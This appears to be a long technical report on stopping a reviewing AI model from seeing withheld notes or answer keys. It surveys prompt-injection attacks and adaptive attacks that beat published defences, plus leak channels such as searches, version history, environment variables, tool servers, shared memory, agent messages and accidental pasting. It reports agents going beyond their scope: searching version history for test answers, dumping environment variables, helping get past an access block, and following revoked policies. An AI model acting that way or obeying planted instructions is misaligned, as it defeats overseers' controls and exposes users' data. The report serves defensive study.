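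An agent sometimes has to follow instructions it finds in a file. In several tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the user asks the agent to follow a project's README step by step. The request is harmless, but the agent has to pick out the one bad step among many good ones. B faces a milder version of this problem, since a submission may legitimately ask its reviewer to rerun a script or look at an appendix.

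Separate detectors have the same difficulty. Kao and colleagues tried 12 rule-based scanners and six detectors built on language models, and none was reliable without too many false alarms. The scanners often flagged harmless READMEs because READMEs normally contain commands and file paths. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections neither looked harmful nor openly contradicted the user. A suggestion to consult some notes would be at least as hard to flag.

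### Why a reading restriction is easy to argue away

Developers train models to refuse plainly harmful requests, such as help with writing malware, so a user who wants such help has to overcome that training as well as any rule in the system prompt. B's restriction has no comparable support, because opening A's notes is the same action as opening the submission, and only one sentence in B's prompt forbids it. Exceptions to reading rules are also common in ordinary work, so a claim that someone has granted one is easy to believe.

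No study here directly compares the two kinds of rule, but several results fit this account. When Kao and colleagues placed the planted step in the README itself, the agent uploaded the private file in six of seven trials but emailed it in only one of seven. Either would have leaked the data, but the agent seems to have treated email as riskier. In Dabirsiaghi's live tests, agents sometimes accepted a forged approval as fact but still refused to steal credentials. Help Net Security reports that Codex refused a short request to install a package, yet obeyed the long, mundane file that contained such a request.

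In each case the models resisted actions that looked dangerous but went along with ones that looked routine. Reading a colleague's notes looks routine, so benchmarks that measure resistance to harmful actions may overstate how well B would resist a request to open them. B has one advantage over the README agents, which is a written rule naming what it may read. The README experiments varied the planted text but didn't test such a rule.

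### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers can add a line to B's prompt telling it to ignore any instructions in the submission. They can also train a model on examples of attacks. Both approaches appear to work when tested against a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt their methods. Their automated attacks generated a text, scored its effect and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table shows the results of the automated attacks on five defences that work through prompting or training.

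| Defence | Method | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks or encodes the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it and not follow instructions in it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
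| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |

With fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two and 2% for MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, human attackers succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight injection defences tested.

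These results show that the defences can be broken, but not that breaking them takes little effort. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources and did not try to measure the effort required. Most reviewers will never face an attacker with those resources, and an extra line in the prompt may well stop an innocent cross-reference or a stock attack.

However, an adaptive attacker can arise without anyone planning it. Suppose a team keeps revising A's prompt, or trains A, to get better scores from B. Like an adaptive attacker, this process proposes text, scores it and keeps what works. If submissions that lead B to the notes or the answer key happen to score well, the process will favour them.

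### The developers' reply

In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (August 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier declared that no AI agent was secure against prompt injection. That is still literally true, but attacks now succeed much less often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but only about 3% of all attempts did, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

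Anthropic's newer models do better still. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's figures from a benchmark of planted instructions. A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

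For comparison, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave attack success rates for that model in November 2025 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The two benchmarks may differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the older rate would have reached 99% after 100 attempts. The lower figure of 63% suggests that some targets resisted every attempt while others failed early.

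Resistance also depends on where the agent works. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. B, which reads files and writes a review, is more like the coding agent.

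However, progress is not steady from one release to the next. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports setbacks in those models' jailbreak resistance, which led it to adjust how they refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI has also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

If each attack has a 0.2% chance of success, 50 hostile submissions with one independent attempt each would have about a 10% chance of at least one success. Many teams could accept that risk for A's notes, though probably not for an answer key. Attacks on a reading restriction may also succeed more than 0.2% of the time, because the request looks innocent.

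Better resistance may not solve the problem of planted instruction files. Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. They advise people to read any instruction file they did not write before giving an agent access to it. For B, the person in charge should check the submission folder for instruction files before each review and make sure the harness never delivers A's messages in the user's turn.

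## Tool calls and messages that bring in withheld material

Contamination occurs when material meant to be withheld from a model enters its context. It can happen without an attacker, and often without any disobedience. Model B's role instruction can influence which tool calls B makes, but B can't inspect a result before it enters B's context. Some material arrives unrequested, because the harness loads it at the start of a session or another model sends it.

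### Searches that cover every folder

Suppose the undefined abbreviation in the submission is "adj. n", and B searches for it. If the harness started B in the project's top folder, a search that names no folder covers the whole project. The search returns each matching line with its file name, and one line might come from A's notes and read "adj. n leaves out the two clinics with odd figures". B's context would then include an exclusion that the submission may not mention, along with A's reason for it.

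It is debatable whether B disobeyed. Its instruction was to read only the submission folder, and B never opened a file anywhere else. A clearer instruction could mention searches, but B would still have to limit every search correctly. Even a list of file names can reveal withheld material, for instance if A named a file after its conclusion.

### Version history

Programmers usually keep a project in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each saved version (a commit) with a short message about the change. Deleting a file removes it from the current version but leaves it in the history. A folder that seems to hold only A's submission may therefore also contain A's drafts and deleted notes, as well as the answer key if the person in charge ever committed it there.

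In tests of software repair, the commit that fixed the fault is the answer to the task. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares harnesses on such tasks. During a manual inspection, its developers found that the environments for one set of 300 tasks still held later commits, including the correct fixes. The software that built the environments had removed later history only from Python projects. For projects in other languages, it had cut the link to the online repository but left the local history intact. An agent could use an identifier from the task description to find the fix.

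The developers then removed the later commits and reran eight models, none of which scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage points, or 24 tasks, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 points and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. Each model had only one run per condition, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. On the other hand, the drops don't count tasks where an agent looked up the fix but could have solved the task without it.

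*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one case in which an agent had to repair a fault in bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The researchers normally replace a project's history with a new one that contains only the faulty version, but here they left the full history in place to imitate a careless setup. Before editing any code, the agent decided to look for the original fix in the history. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* also mentions that Claude models have searched version history for the answers to a coding test.

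Programmers routinely check the version history, and B could do so without breaking the wording of its instruction. If the submission folder has its own history, A's deleted notes are still inside the one folder that B may read.

Agents can also add to the problem by saving what they have read. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), commits made with AI assistance exposed passwords and keys at twice the human rate in 2025. The figures come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks.

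### Output from scripts and other runs

B can receive withheld material just by running programs it is allowed to run. If B reruns A's analysis script as part of a careful review, the harness returns whatever the script prints, which could include A's comments on intermediate results. If A's project has a script that checks results against the answer key, a failed check might print the expected value.

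Programs also leave behind files such as logs, test reports and saved intermediate results, and runs that look separate may write these to the same place. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined 14 cases from public repositories of agent software. In the scoring setup for SWE-bench Pro, two attempts at the same task produced different result files but shared a workspace, where one attempt could overwrite the other's work. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, runs had separate browser sessions but shared the same applications and accounts, so a change made in one run could affect the next. The paper lists this as a possible path but did not observe a leak. A retail test kept its runs independent by loading fresh data for each trial.

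Starting B in a new session therefore gives it an empty conversation, but possibly the same folders, accounts and databases that A used.

### Configuration files and environment variables

Environment variables are named settings that the operating system passes to each program it starts. They often hold passwords and database addresses, and projects often store them in a configuration file. For B, a harmful setting would be one that contains the location of the answer key or a password that opens it. A role instruction that only names folders doesn't cover environment variables.

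NordLayer, which sells network security, describes two incidents in TechRadar's *I leaked secrets*. In one, an engineer asked a coding assistant to examine some software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for one access token, but the file also contained production passwords and credentials for two other company systems. The assistant read the entire file in 10 sessions over three weeks. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead. Only this last step went beyond the project's instructions.

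In the other incident, a company's official connection to its internal documentation appeared to block an assistant from some pages. An employee asked whether an access token would give it another way in, and the assistant said it would. In this case, a person helped the model get around the limit. NordLayer found both incidents with its own monitoring product, and the article doesn't name the companies involved. The incidents are plausible illustrations, but they don't show how common such leaks are.

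*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested similar behaviour on a large scale. In its main example, a user asks an agent to move an old database to a new format and to reuse the existing configuration. The folder contains the old database, the new format and a file with two fake production credentials, which the prompt gives no permission to use. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 read the database files, opened the credentials file and wrote the production database's full address into the migration script, when it should have used the variable name. The other three harnesses in the example made the same kind of mistake. No instruction prohibited this, and the request to reuse existing configuration could easily have sounded like permission.

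The full test covered four harnesses and five models, with 500 runs for each of the 20 combinations. All the requests were harmless, but in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs, the agent did something outside the scope of its request.

| Harness | Average rate | Lowest rate with any model | Highest rate with any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 11.2% | 4.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 18.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
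| Claude Code | 14.6% | 5.4% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 23.2% (MiniMax-M2) |
| Codex | 16.1% | 6.4% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 25.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| OpenHands | 36.2% | 22.6% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 57.2% (GLM-5) |

The harness accounted for 56% of the variation between combinations, the model for 21%, and particular pairings of the two for the remaining 23%. GLM-5, for example, went out of scope in 57.2% of runs in OpenHands but 8.0% in Claude Code. A model's breach rate in one harness therefore does not reliably predict its rate in another.

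The harness ranking is less certain. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Sonnet 4.6's rate in OpenHands was 1.1%, far below its rate in Claude Code. In the new test, its rate in OpenHands was 42.8%, more than twice its rate in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues think part of the increase comes from a new scoring rule, which counts any run that adds or deletes an unrequested file. They acknowledge this rule also counts changes the user would have accepted.

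They also call their results elicitation rates and warn against reading them as natural frequencies. Their software ran more tests on the kinds of scenario that had already caused trouble, and it added pressure such as a claim of urgency or a tempting extra file. Many of the counted actions, such as deleting a file, also would not bring withheld material into the context. So 19.51% is not an estimate of how often B would read A's notes. The test does show that agents can go beyond a harmless request in all 20 combinations.

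### Tool servers and the confused deputy

B may have tools that come from outside its harness. Many of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. A separate program, called an MCP server, offers the agent a set of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. When the server runs on the user's computer, it can usually open any file the user can. Approving a tool call lets the request go ahead but doesn't limit which files the server can open. Even in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent whose code runs inside a virtual machine, Anthropic runs local tool servers outside that machine.

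Security engineers call the resulting problem the confused deputy, in which a program with wide rights uses them on behalf of someone with narrow ones. In the running example, the server is the deputy and B has the narrow rights. B's role instruction goes to the model and never reaches the server. If B asks a documentation tool to summarise the project, the server may therefore read all three folders and return a summary that draws on A's notes. This can happen even when B's request is reasonable and the server works as its developer intended.

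The security firm Quarkslab built a demonstration medical assistant with a tool that fetched a patient's history by number. The tool returned any record requested, so a patient logged in as number 1 could get someone else's history by asking for it. Quarkslab then added a line to the system prompt that limited the assistant to the logged-in patient. The same request now failed, but an instruction hidden in an uploaded document still obtained the other record. Changing the tool to check the requested number against the login stopped this attack.

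The demonstration used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, and current models would probably follow the hidden instruction less often. But the tool's flaw doesn't depend on the model. Before the fix, the tool would also have returned the wrong record if the patient number had been mistyped.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for this kind of flaw in published tool servers. They collected 21,097 listings and were able to classify 4,806 servers, of which 787 (16.4%) could work with files even though their main purpose was something else. This is often legitimate, since a note-taking tool has to save its notes somewhere, but it means you can't tell from a server's category whether it can open files.

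Huang and colleagues worked out which files each selected tool needed, placed a fake credential elsewhere, and tried to make the tool return it. They confirmed 150 cases of access beyond the expected scope, and in 136 the tool's response contained the exact text of the fake credential. When they repeated the attempts inside a sandbox that enforced the expected scope, the tools did not return the credential. They also reported 13 sets of findings to developers, including two flaws in Anthropic's server for Git that Anthropic has since fixed.

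Huang and colleagues tested the tools that looked most likely to fail, so the 150 cases don't show how common these flaws are among tools in general. They also assumed that an attacker controls what the agent asks for, and they inferred each tool's proper scope themselves. A reviewer would encounter these flaws less often if no attacker controlled its requests. Still, the tests show that a tool can have much more access than its description states.

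### Shared memory

Some harnesses save facts from one session and load them in the next. Anthropic notes that a growing share of what an agent works from is kept between sessions, including saved memories, project instruction files and the working folders of scheduled agents. If A and B use the same store, B may start its review with a line A saved, such as "the outliers in March are data-entry errors". The line loads automatically and may carry no sign that it came from A.

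In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "unintentional cross-user contamination" for a related problem, in which one person's saved material affects an agent's work for someone else without anyone intending harm.

Better storage can prevent some of this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, who traced leaks between users to a search that drew on everyone's saved entries. Giving each user a separate store, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership after the search each blocked the leak. But all three measures distinguish between users, and A and B normally work for the same user. An ownership check would let B see A's entries unless the system also recorded which model had saved them.

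Turning memory off may not be enough if the models still share folders. The same survey cites a study of agents whose system prompts gave them harmful goals. With the memory tool disabled, some still passed those goals to later agents through shared files. A has no such goals, but an ordinary progress file would pass on its conclusions in the same way.

### Messages between agents

When one model hands work to another, it may pass on much more background than the recipient needs, because adding background usually seems helpful. The recipient then gets this text even if its role instruction would not have allowed it to open the original file.

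*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured leaks of private facts in 1,000 invented tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with private facts, typically 29, of which about three were needed. A scheduling task might require the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. One agent coordinated the work and another carried it out. *AgentLeak* counted a leak whenever an unneeded fact appeared in the final output, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory.

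Messages between agents contained a leak in 68.8% of the 4,979 runs, shared memory in 46.7% and final outputs in 27.2%. With all five models, messages contained leaks more often than final outputs did.

| Model | Runs with a leak in messages | Runs with a leak in the final output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.3% | 41.2% |
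| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 17.2% |
| Mistral Large | 96.2% | 47.5% |

In 41.7% of all runs, the agents leaked something internally but the final output was clean. These were about 60% of the runs with any leak, so a person who checked only final outputs would have missed most of the runs that leaked. Searching the messages for exact wording would not have helped much either, because 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified were paraphrases.

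Half of the tasks involved no attack, and they leaked about as often as the rest, at 69.3% in messages and 26.6% in final outputs. A smaller attack-free sample gave only 28% to 35% for messages, depending on the software that connected the agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in the larger set, but that explanation can't be right if the larger set's attack-free tasks leaked just as much. The true rate for ordinary work is unclear, and current models may do better than these five, all from 2024. The definition of a leak is also strict, since both agents worked for the same organisation, but it suits the running example because A's reasoning harms the review even if it never leaves the project.

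Instructions barely reduced leaks in internal messages. On a separate set of tasks without attacks, a prompt about privacy reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. A defence based on separate roles reduced final-output leaks to 22% and internal leaks to 28%. In another test, a program removed unnecessary facts from messages and memory before they reached the other agent. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the removed facts.

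Material can also travel through several models. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) set up a chain of four roles, from a planner to a validator that produced the final output. All four used GPT-4o-mini, each with its own system prompt and context. The researchers planted material with the planner only. With no countermeasure, it reached the validator's output in 75% of runs through messages, tool results or shared records.

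All four roles showed the planted material in only 39% of runs. In another 36%, it reached the final output although at least one earlier role had shown no trace of it, so checking only one role can miss material that gets through. Separate system prompts and contexts did not stop the material from passing between the four roles, but the percentages may not apply to a handover from A to B, because the researchers planted the material on purpose and used a small, old model.

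If B needs a handover from A, the safest handover contains only the submission. A summary that A writes for B may well include the reasons behind A's choices, and B can't avoid reading them.

### A checklist for model B

The table applies these channels to B, whose role instruction is still "read only the submission folder". The last column lists what the person in charge should find out before the review starts.

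| Channel | What could enter B's context | Would B have to disobey? | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and file lists | Lines from A's notes or the key; revealing file names | Arguably, if the search covers the whole project | Which folders a search covers by default |
| Version history | A's drafts and deleted notes; an old copy of the key | No, if the submission folder has its own history | Whether the folder contains any history |
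| Output from scripts and other runs | Expected values; A's comments in logs | No | What the scripts print and where earlier runs saved files |
| Configuration and environment variables | The key's location or password | No | Which settings B's commands inherit |
| Tool servers | Text from any file that the server can open | No | Whose rights each server has |
| Shared memory | Conclusions saved during A's session | No | Whether A and B use the same account or store |
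| Messages between agents | A's reasons, often paraphrased | No | Who writes the text that B receives, and from what material |

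## Accidental pasting and what cannot be undone

Withheld material can also reach model B even when every model and tool works correctly. A person may paste A's notes into B's session or write a script that puts them there. B then has the notes in its context even though it followed its role instruction exactly.

### How people pass on withheld text

The simplest mistake is pasting the wrong text. For example, the person in charge might copy a paragraph from A's notes to check a date, forget to copy the submission afterwards, and paste the paragraph into B's session. They can also paste the right text into the wrong chat window when two similar ones are open.

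Someone who wants to give B the result of A's work may also paste the whole conversation by accident, including A's false starts and its reasons for each choice. A script that builds B's prompt from all the text files in a project will make the same mistake on every run once somebody saves A's notes there.

Attachments often contain more than the page shows, such as comments, tracked changes and earlier wording. Dutch ministries have had this problem with documents they published online, and a government letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, reports that early analyses found wrongly filled metadata fields in about 23% of published documents. The Dutch privacy regulator's annual report on data breaches, *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026), adds that many organisations cover text with a digital black marker that leaves it in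 the file. B may receive such hidden text, depending on how its harness converts the attachment, and the person attaching it usually can't tell.

A summary is riskier than it looks. UT Austin's slides advise people to hand over original files rather than retold chat transcripts, because the first things a retelling loses are the source links, the qualifiers and the open questions. After two rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left. That is almost the worst selection to give B, because it includes A's verdict and omits the evidence B could have used to check it.

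A chat product with shared memory can carry text from one chat to another without pasting. This may happen when a person discusses A's notes in one chat and then opens a new chat for B under the same account.

File permissions don't prevent accidental pasting, because they limit B's tool calls and pasting doesn't involve any. The person is allowed to open the notes, so the operating system lets them copy the text, and the harness adds it to B's context with the authority of a user's message.

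### How often people paste restricted material

Nobody appears to have counted how often people paste one model's notes into another model's session. The closest figures cover employees who put restricted material into AI tools.

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. They found these users by screening a representative sample of 3,270 adults in mid-2024. Of the 601 who used chatbots at work, 39% had shared material they had not created. When asked about sensitive information, 29% said they never entered any, 22% said they always redacted it, and the other 49% redacted it sometimes, rarely or never. But about 92% or more had never entered a password, bank account or passport number at work.

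*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) surveyed 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. It found that 48% of employees who use AI had uploaded company information, such as financial or customer data, to public AI tools, and about a third did so at least sometimes. Among employees whose employer had banned generative AI, 67% reported this kind of conduct, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy.

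These figures can't show that bans fail, although the survey report suggests they may. Employers with the most sensitive data may be the most likely to impose a ban. The measure also appears to include using AI against company policy, which is hard to do where no policy exists. The figures do show that many people break a written rule about what they may upload, so people can easily cause a soft separation to fail too.

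Both surveys rely on self-reports, and most of these uploads were probably deliberate. Accidental pastes could be much rarer, or people could be making them without noticing, in which case they couldn't report them in a survey.

Official records contain far fewer cases. In May 2025 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), searched the breach reports it held from government departments and found none about personal data placed in an AI chatbot. The search was narrow, because the ICO typically deletes such records two years after closing a case and doesn't track confidential information that isn't personal. By 2024 the Dutch regulator had received several reports of personal data being entered into chatbots. In one, described by the IT magazine Computable, an employee of a medical practice had entered patients' data against the agreed rules.

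Many data breaches come from ordinary handling of information. Letters and e-mails accounted for 29,434 of the 39,407 breaches reported to the Dutch regulator in 2025, and cyberattacks for 2,428. The total for letters and e-mails includes bulk reports, which mostly concern misdirected letters. The regulator's figures don't count chatbot cases separately.

In March 2025, a temporary worker at a reconstruction authority in New South Wales, Australia, uploaded a spreadsheet with more than 12,000 rows of personal information to an unapproved AI tool. According to Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals*, the authority confirmed the full scale only in October. Coyer's *Cyber Chief Turns to ChatGPT as Public AI Tools Tempt Executives* describes how even the acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA used ChatGPT, under a temporary exception to the agency's block.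 Uploads of sensitive contracting documents reportedly set off several security warnings.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

After a paste, the obvious repair is to tell B to disregard the text, but whether this is enough depends partly on what the text was. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), most AI judges performed about as well when they were given completely irrelevant information alongside the prompts they had to assess. If somebody accidentally pastes in a train timetable, B can probably carry on. A's notes are different because they bear directly on what B has to judge.

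Experiments on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand, come closer to this case. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested several remedies on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, including an instruction to ignore the hint, step-by-step reasoning and reflection. None effectively reduced the bias on the study's "expert" questions. On one question, GPT-4's average answer was 10.00 with no hint. With step-by-step reasoning, it averaged 13.52 after one hint and 8.73 after another. When it received both hints, the average was 10.07.

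The study therefore recommends collecting hints from several directions. For B, that would mean adding an analysis that disagrees with A's. This might balance the influence of A's conclusion, but B should not see either opinion. Newer models may be less susceptible to anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning reduced the effect more than any other remedy, although no remedy removed it.

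A clear correction doesn't fully cancel a statement either. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) used 200 short texts in which one sentence gave a fact and the next corrected it, for example by moving a meeting from Thursday to Monday. It measured how likely each model was to continue with the old day or the new one. In a control version, Thursday was the day of a dinner instead, so the model still saw the word.

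In eight of nine models, the corrected statement made the odds of the old value against the new one about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in the control (a shift of 0.6 to 2.3 nats). The models could still give the right answer most of the time, since very small odds remain small even after a tenfold increase. The ninth model's predictions moved away from the old value. A shift like that would also be a problem for B, because a reviewer that leans against A's conclusion after being told to ignore it is still responding to the notes.

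The way models process text helps explain these results. At each position in a text, a model computes an internal representation that can draw on everything before it, and it predicts the next word from the representation at the last position. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traced what happens when an unrelated sentence about computers comes before a question about Germany. Information from that sentence could be present at the last position along with the information that supported the right answer. Avoiding the unrelated sentence at that stage did not by itself remove what it had already contributed. Similarly, an instruction to ignore A's notes leaves them in the context.

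### Asking a model to act as if it did not know

A stronger version of the instruction asks B to review the submission as though it had never seen the notes. Researchers have tested a similar request on forecasting. Models have already learned about many past events in training, so to test how well they predict events, some researchers tell them to use only what was known before a certain date.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, compared this pretence with real ignorance. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 had been settled before any of the models' training data ended, and the rest after all of it had. The models had to give a probability p for each event, and Li and colleagues scored it with the Brier score:

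(p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models would do no better on the old questions than on the new ones.

Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap overall, with 91% closed for business questions but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. By the same logic, a striking conclusion in A's notes might be harder to set aside than a minor detail, though they didn't test that.

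The new questions may have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, so a difference in general ability doesn't explain the result.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. In the models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the written reasoning did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. B could similarly write a review that never mentions the notes but reaches A's conclusion because of them.

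These experiments concern knowledge from training, which opening a new session cannot remove. Pasted text may be easier or harder to suppress. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reduced leakage by changing the prompt, but warns that its method "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

Asking B whether the paste affected its review isn't a reliable check either. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) looks for cases where removing words from the context changes a model's output even though the model judges that it would not. A sincere-sounding "no" from B may therefore be wrong.

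### Withdrawn facts in an agent's memory

The danger is greater when the material has reached a memory store that later sessions use. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) studied five systems that store facts for AI agents, some of which mark an outdated fact as revoked instead of deleting it. Shen and colleagues loaded each system with an old policy and its replacement, then asked an agent to make a decision. In one of the nine scenarios, the old policy let a company send personal data to outside vendors and the new one prohibited it.

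Two systems, one with its default filter switched off, returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first every time. The agent saw the text of the policies but not the mark showing which one was revoked. Across nine models, agents followed the revoked policy in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The table shows how much each countermeasure lowered that rate.

| Countermeasure | Trials in which the agent followed the revoked policy |
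|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Removal of revoked facts before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction made no difference for GLM-5.2, and Gemma 3 27B followed the old policy slightly more often with the instruction than without it. But the test made the instruction hard to follow, because the agents had no reliable way to tell which policy it referred to. A person who tells B to ignore "the paragraph I pasted just now" identifies the text much more clearly. The 37.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often B would use pasted notes, and the anchoring and correction experiments are better evidence.

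The second part of the study matters more for cleaning up after a paste. Agents often save a note of what they decided, and the system treats that note as a new and valid fact. Shen and colleagues took the runs in which an agent had followed the revoked policy and copied the agent's decision directly into the store. They then gave new agents related tasks while the filter removed the original policy. The filter no longer brought the rate of unsafe choices to zero, and the new agents made the unsafe choice in 72% to 83% of runs. When the decision went through the system's ordinary intake instead, the system discarded most of the notes and the rate was 7% to 13%.

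A reviewer using the same store received its own question and never saw the first agent's proposal directly, but it made the same unsafe choice in 341 of the 354 runs in which the first agent had done so. When the first agent saved no note, the reviewer still repeated the choice in 294 of 360 runs, because its own search returned the revoked policy. Filtering the revoked policy out of every agent's reads prevented all of these errors. So deleting the pasted paragraph is not enough if model B has already saved a conclusion based on it.

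### What to do after a paste

Because an instruction can't reliably undo the paste, the person in charge should replace the session:

1. Stop B before it produces anything else, and don't ask it to forget the text.
2. Record exactly what entered, when, in which session, and which output B had last completed. Keep this record where B can't reach it, since it contains or describes the withheld material.
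3. Discard the session and everything it saved after the paste, including memory entries, summaries and working notes.
4. Start a new session with the original prompt and a clean copy of the submission.
5. Mark every output that B produced after the paste, along with any later work that used it.

The second step is easiest while the text is still on the clipboard or the screen. The New South Wales authority needed about seven months to work out the full scale of its upload, and a reviewer's outputs could spread through a project in much less time. Knowing exactly when the paste happened also saves work, because anything B finished before then is unaffected.

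Some harnesses let a user return to an earlier point in a conversation. The user can do this instead of starting a new session if the harness really drops all the later messages and B has saved nothing since that point.

The marked outputs may still be useful. A review written with A's notes in view can find real errors, and the person in charge can check each one against the submission. But the review can't count as one by a model that had not seen the notes. If the paste contained the answer key, the person in charge should throw out the affected scores.

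Restarting a short review takes little time. In a session that has run for hours, people will be tempted to carry on, which is reasonable if the pasted text is plainly unrelated and they record the mistake. The person who pasted it may not be the best judge of whether it was unrelated, so a colleague should decide in doubtful cases.

### When a fresh session is not enough

Starting a new session removes the pasted text from B's context, but the person who pasted it still remembers it. If they read in A's notes that two clinics had odd figures, they might ask the new session to "look closely at how the clinics were selected". That prompt contains none of A's wording, but it directs B to A's concern. Reusing the original prompt unchanged avoids this. If the prompt has to change, someone who hasn't seen the notes should write it.

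The same person, who knows the answer key, can also influence the result afterwards by rerunning B until its review looks right and keeping only that review. Deciding the number of runs beforehand and keeping all of them prevents this.

Restarting B is also not enough if A has already revised its submission in response to the contaminated review, because B's new session would read a submission that contains the effects of the paste. The person in charge has to go back to the version from before that review.

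An answer key pasted into a chat by accident may need to be replaced. Some chat providers train later models on what people enter, and 54% of the regular users Grosse and Ebert surveyed didn't know their data could be used for this. If a later model learns the key in training, it will have the key in every new session. The person in charge should check the provider's terms and the account's settings, and write a new key if they can't rule out use in training.

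## Enforcing the separation outside the model

A fresh session can repair a leak, but preventing one requires keeping A's notes and the answer key where nothing B does can bring them into its context. The person in charge needs to decide exactly what the separation should achieve before choosing a tool.

### The rule as a property

"Read only the submission folder" describes how B should behave. Enforcement needs a rule about the result, and the strictest such rule is noninterference, which means that changing the withheld material changes nothing in the model's output. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the definition compares probabilities:

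P(output | secret = s) = P(output | secret = s′) for all s and s′

In this case, the secret is the answer key and the output is B's review. If noninterference holds, replacing the real key with a wrong one or a blank page before B starts does not change the probability of any possible review.

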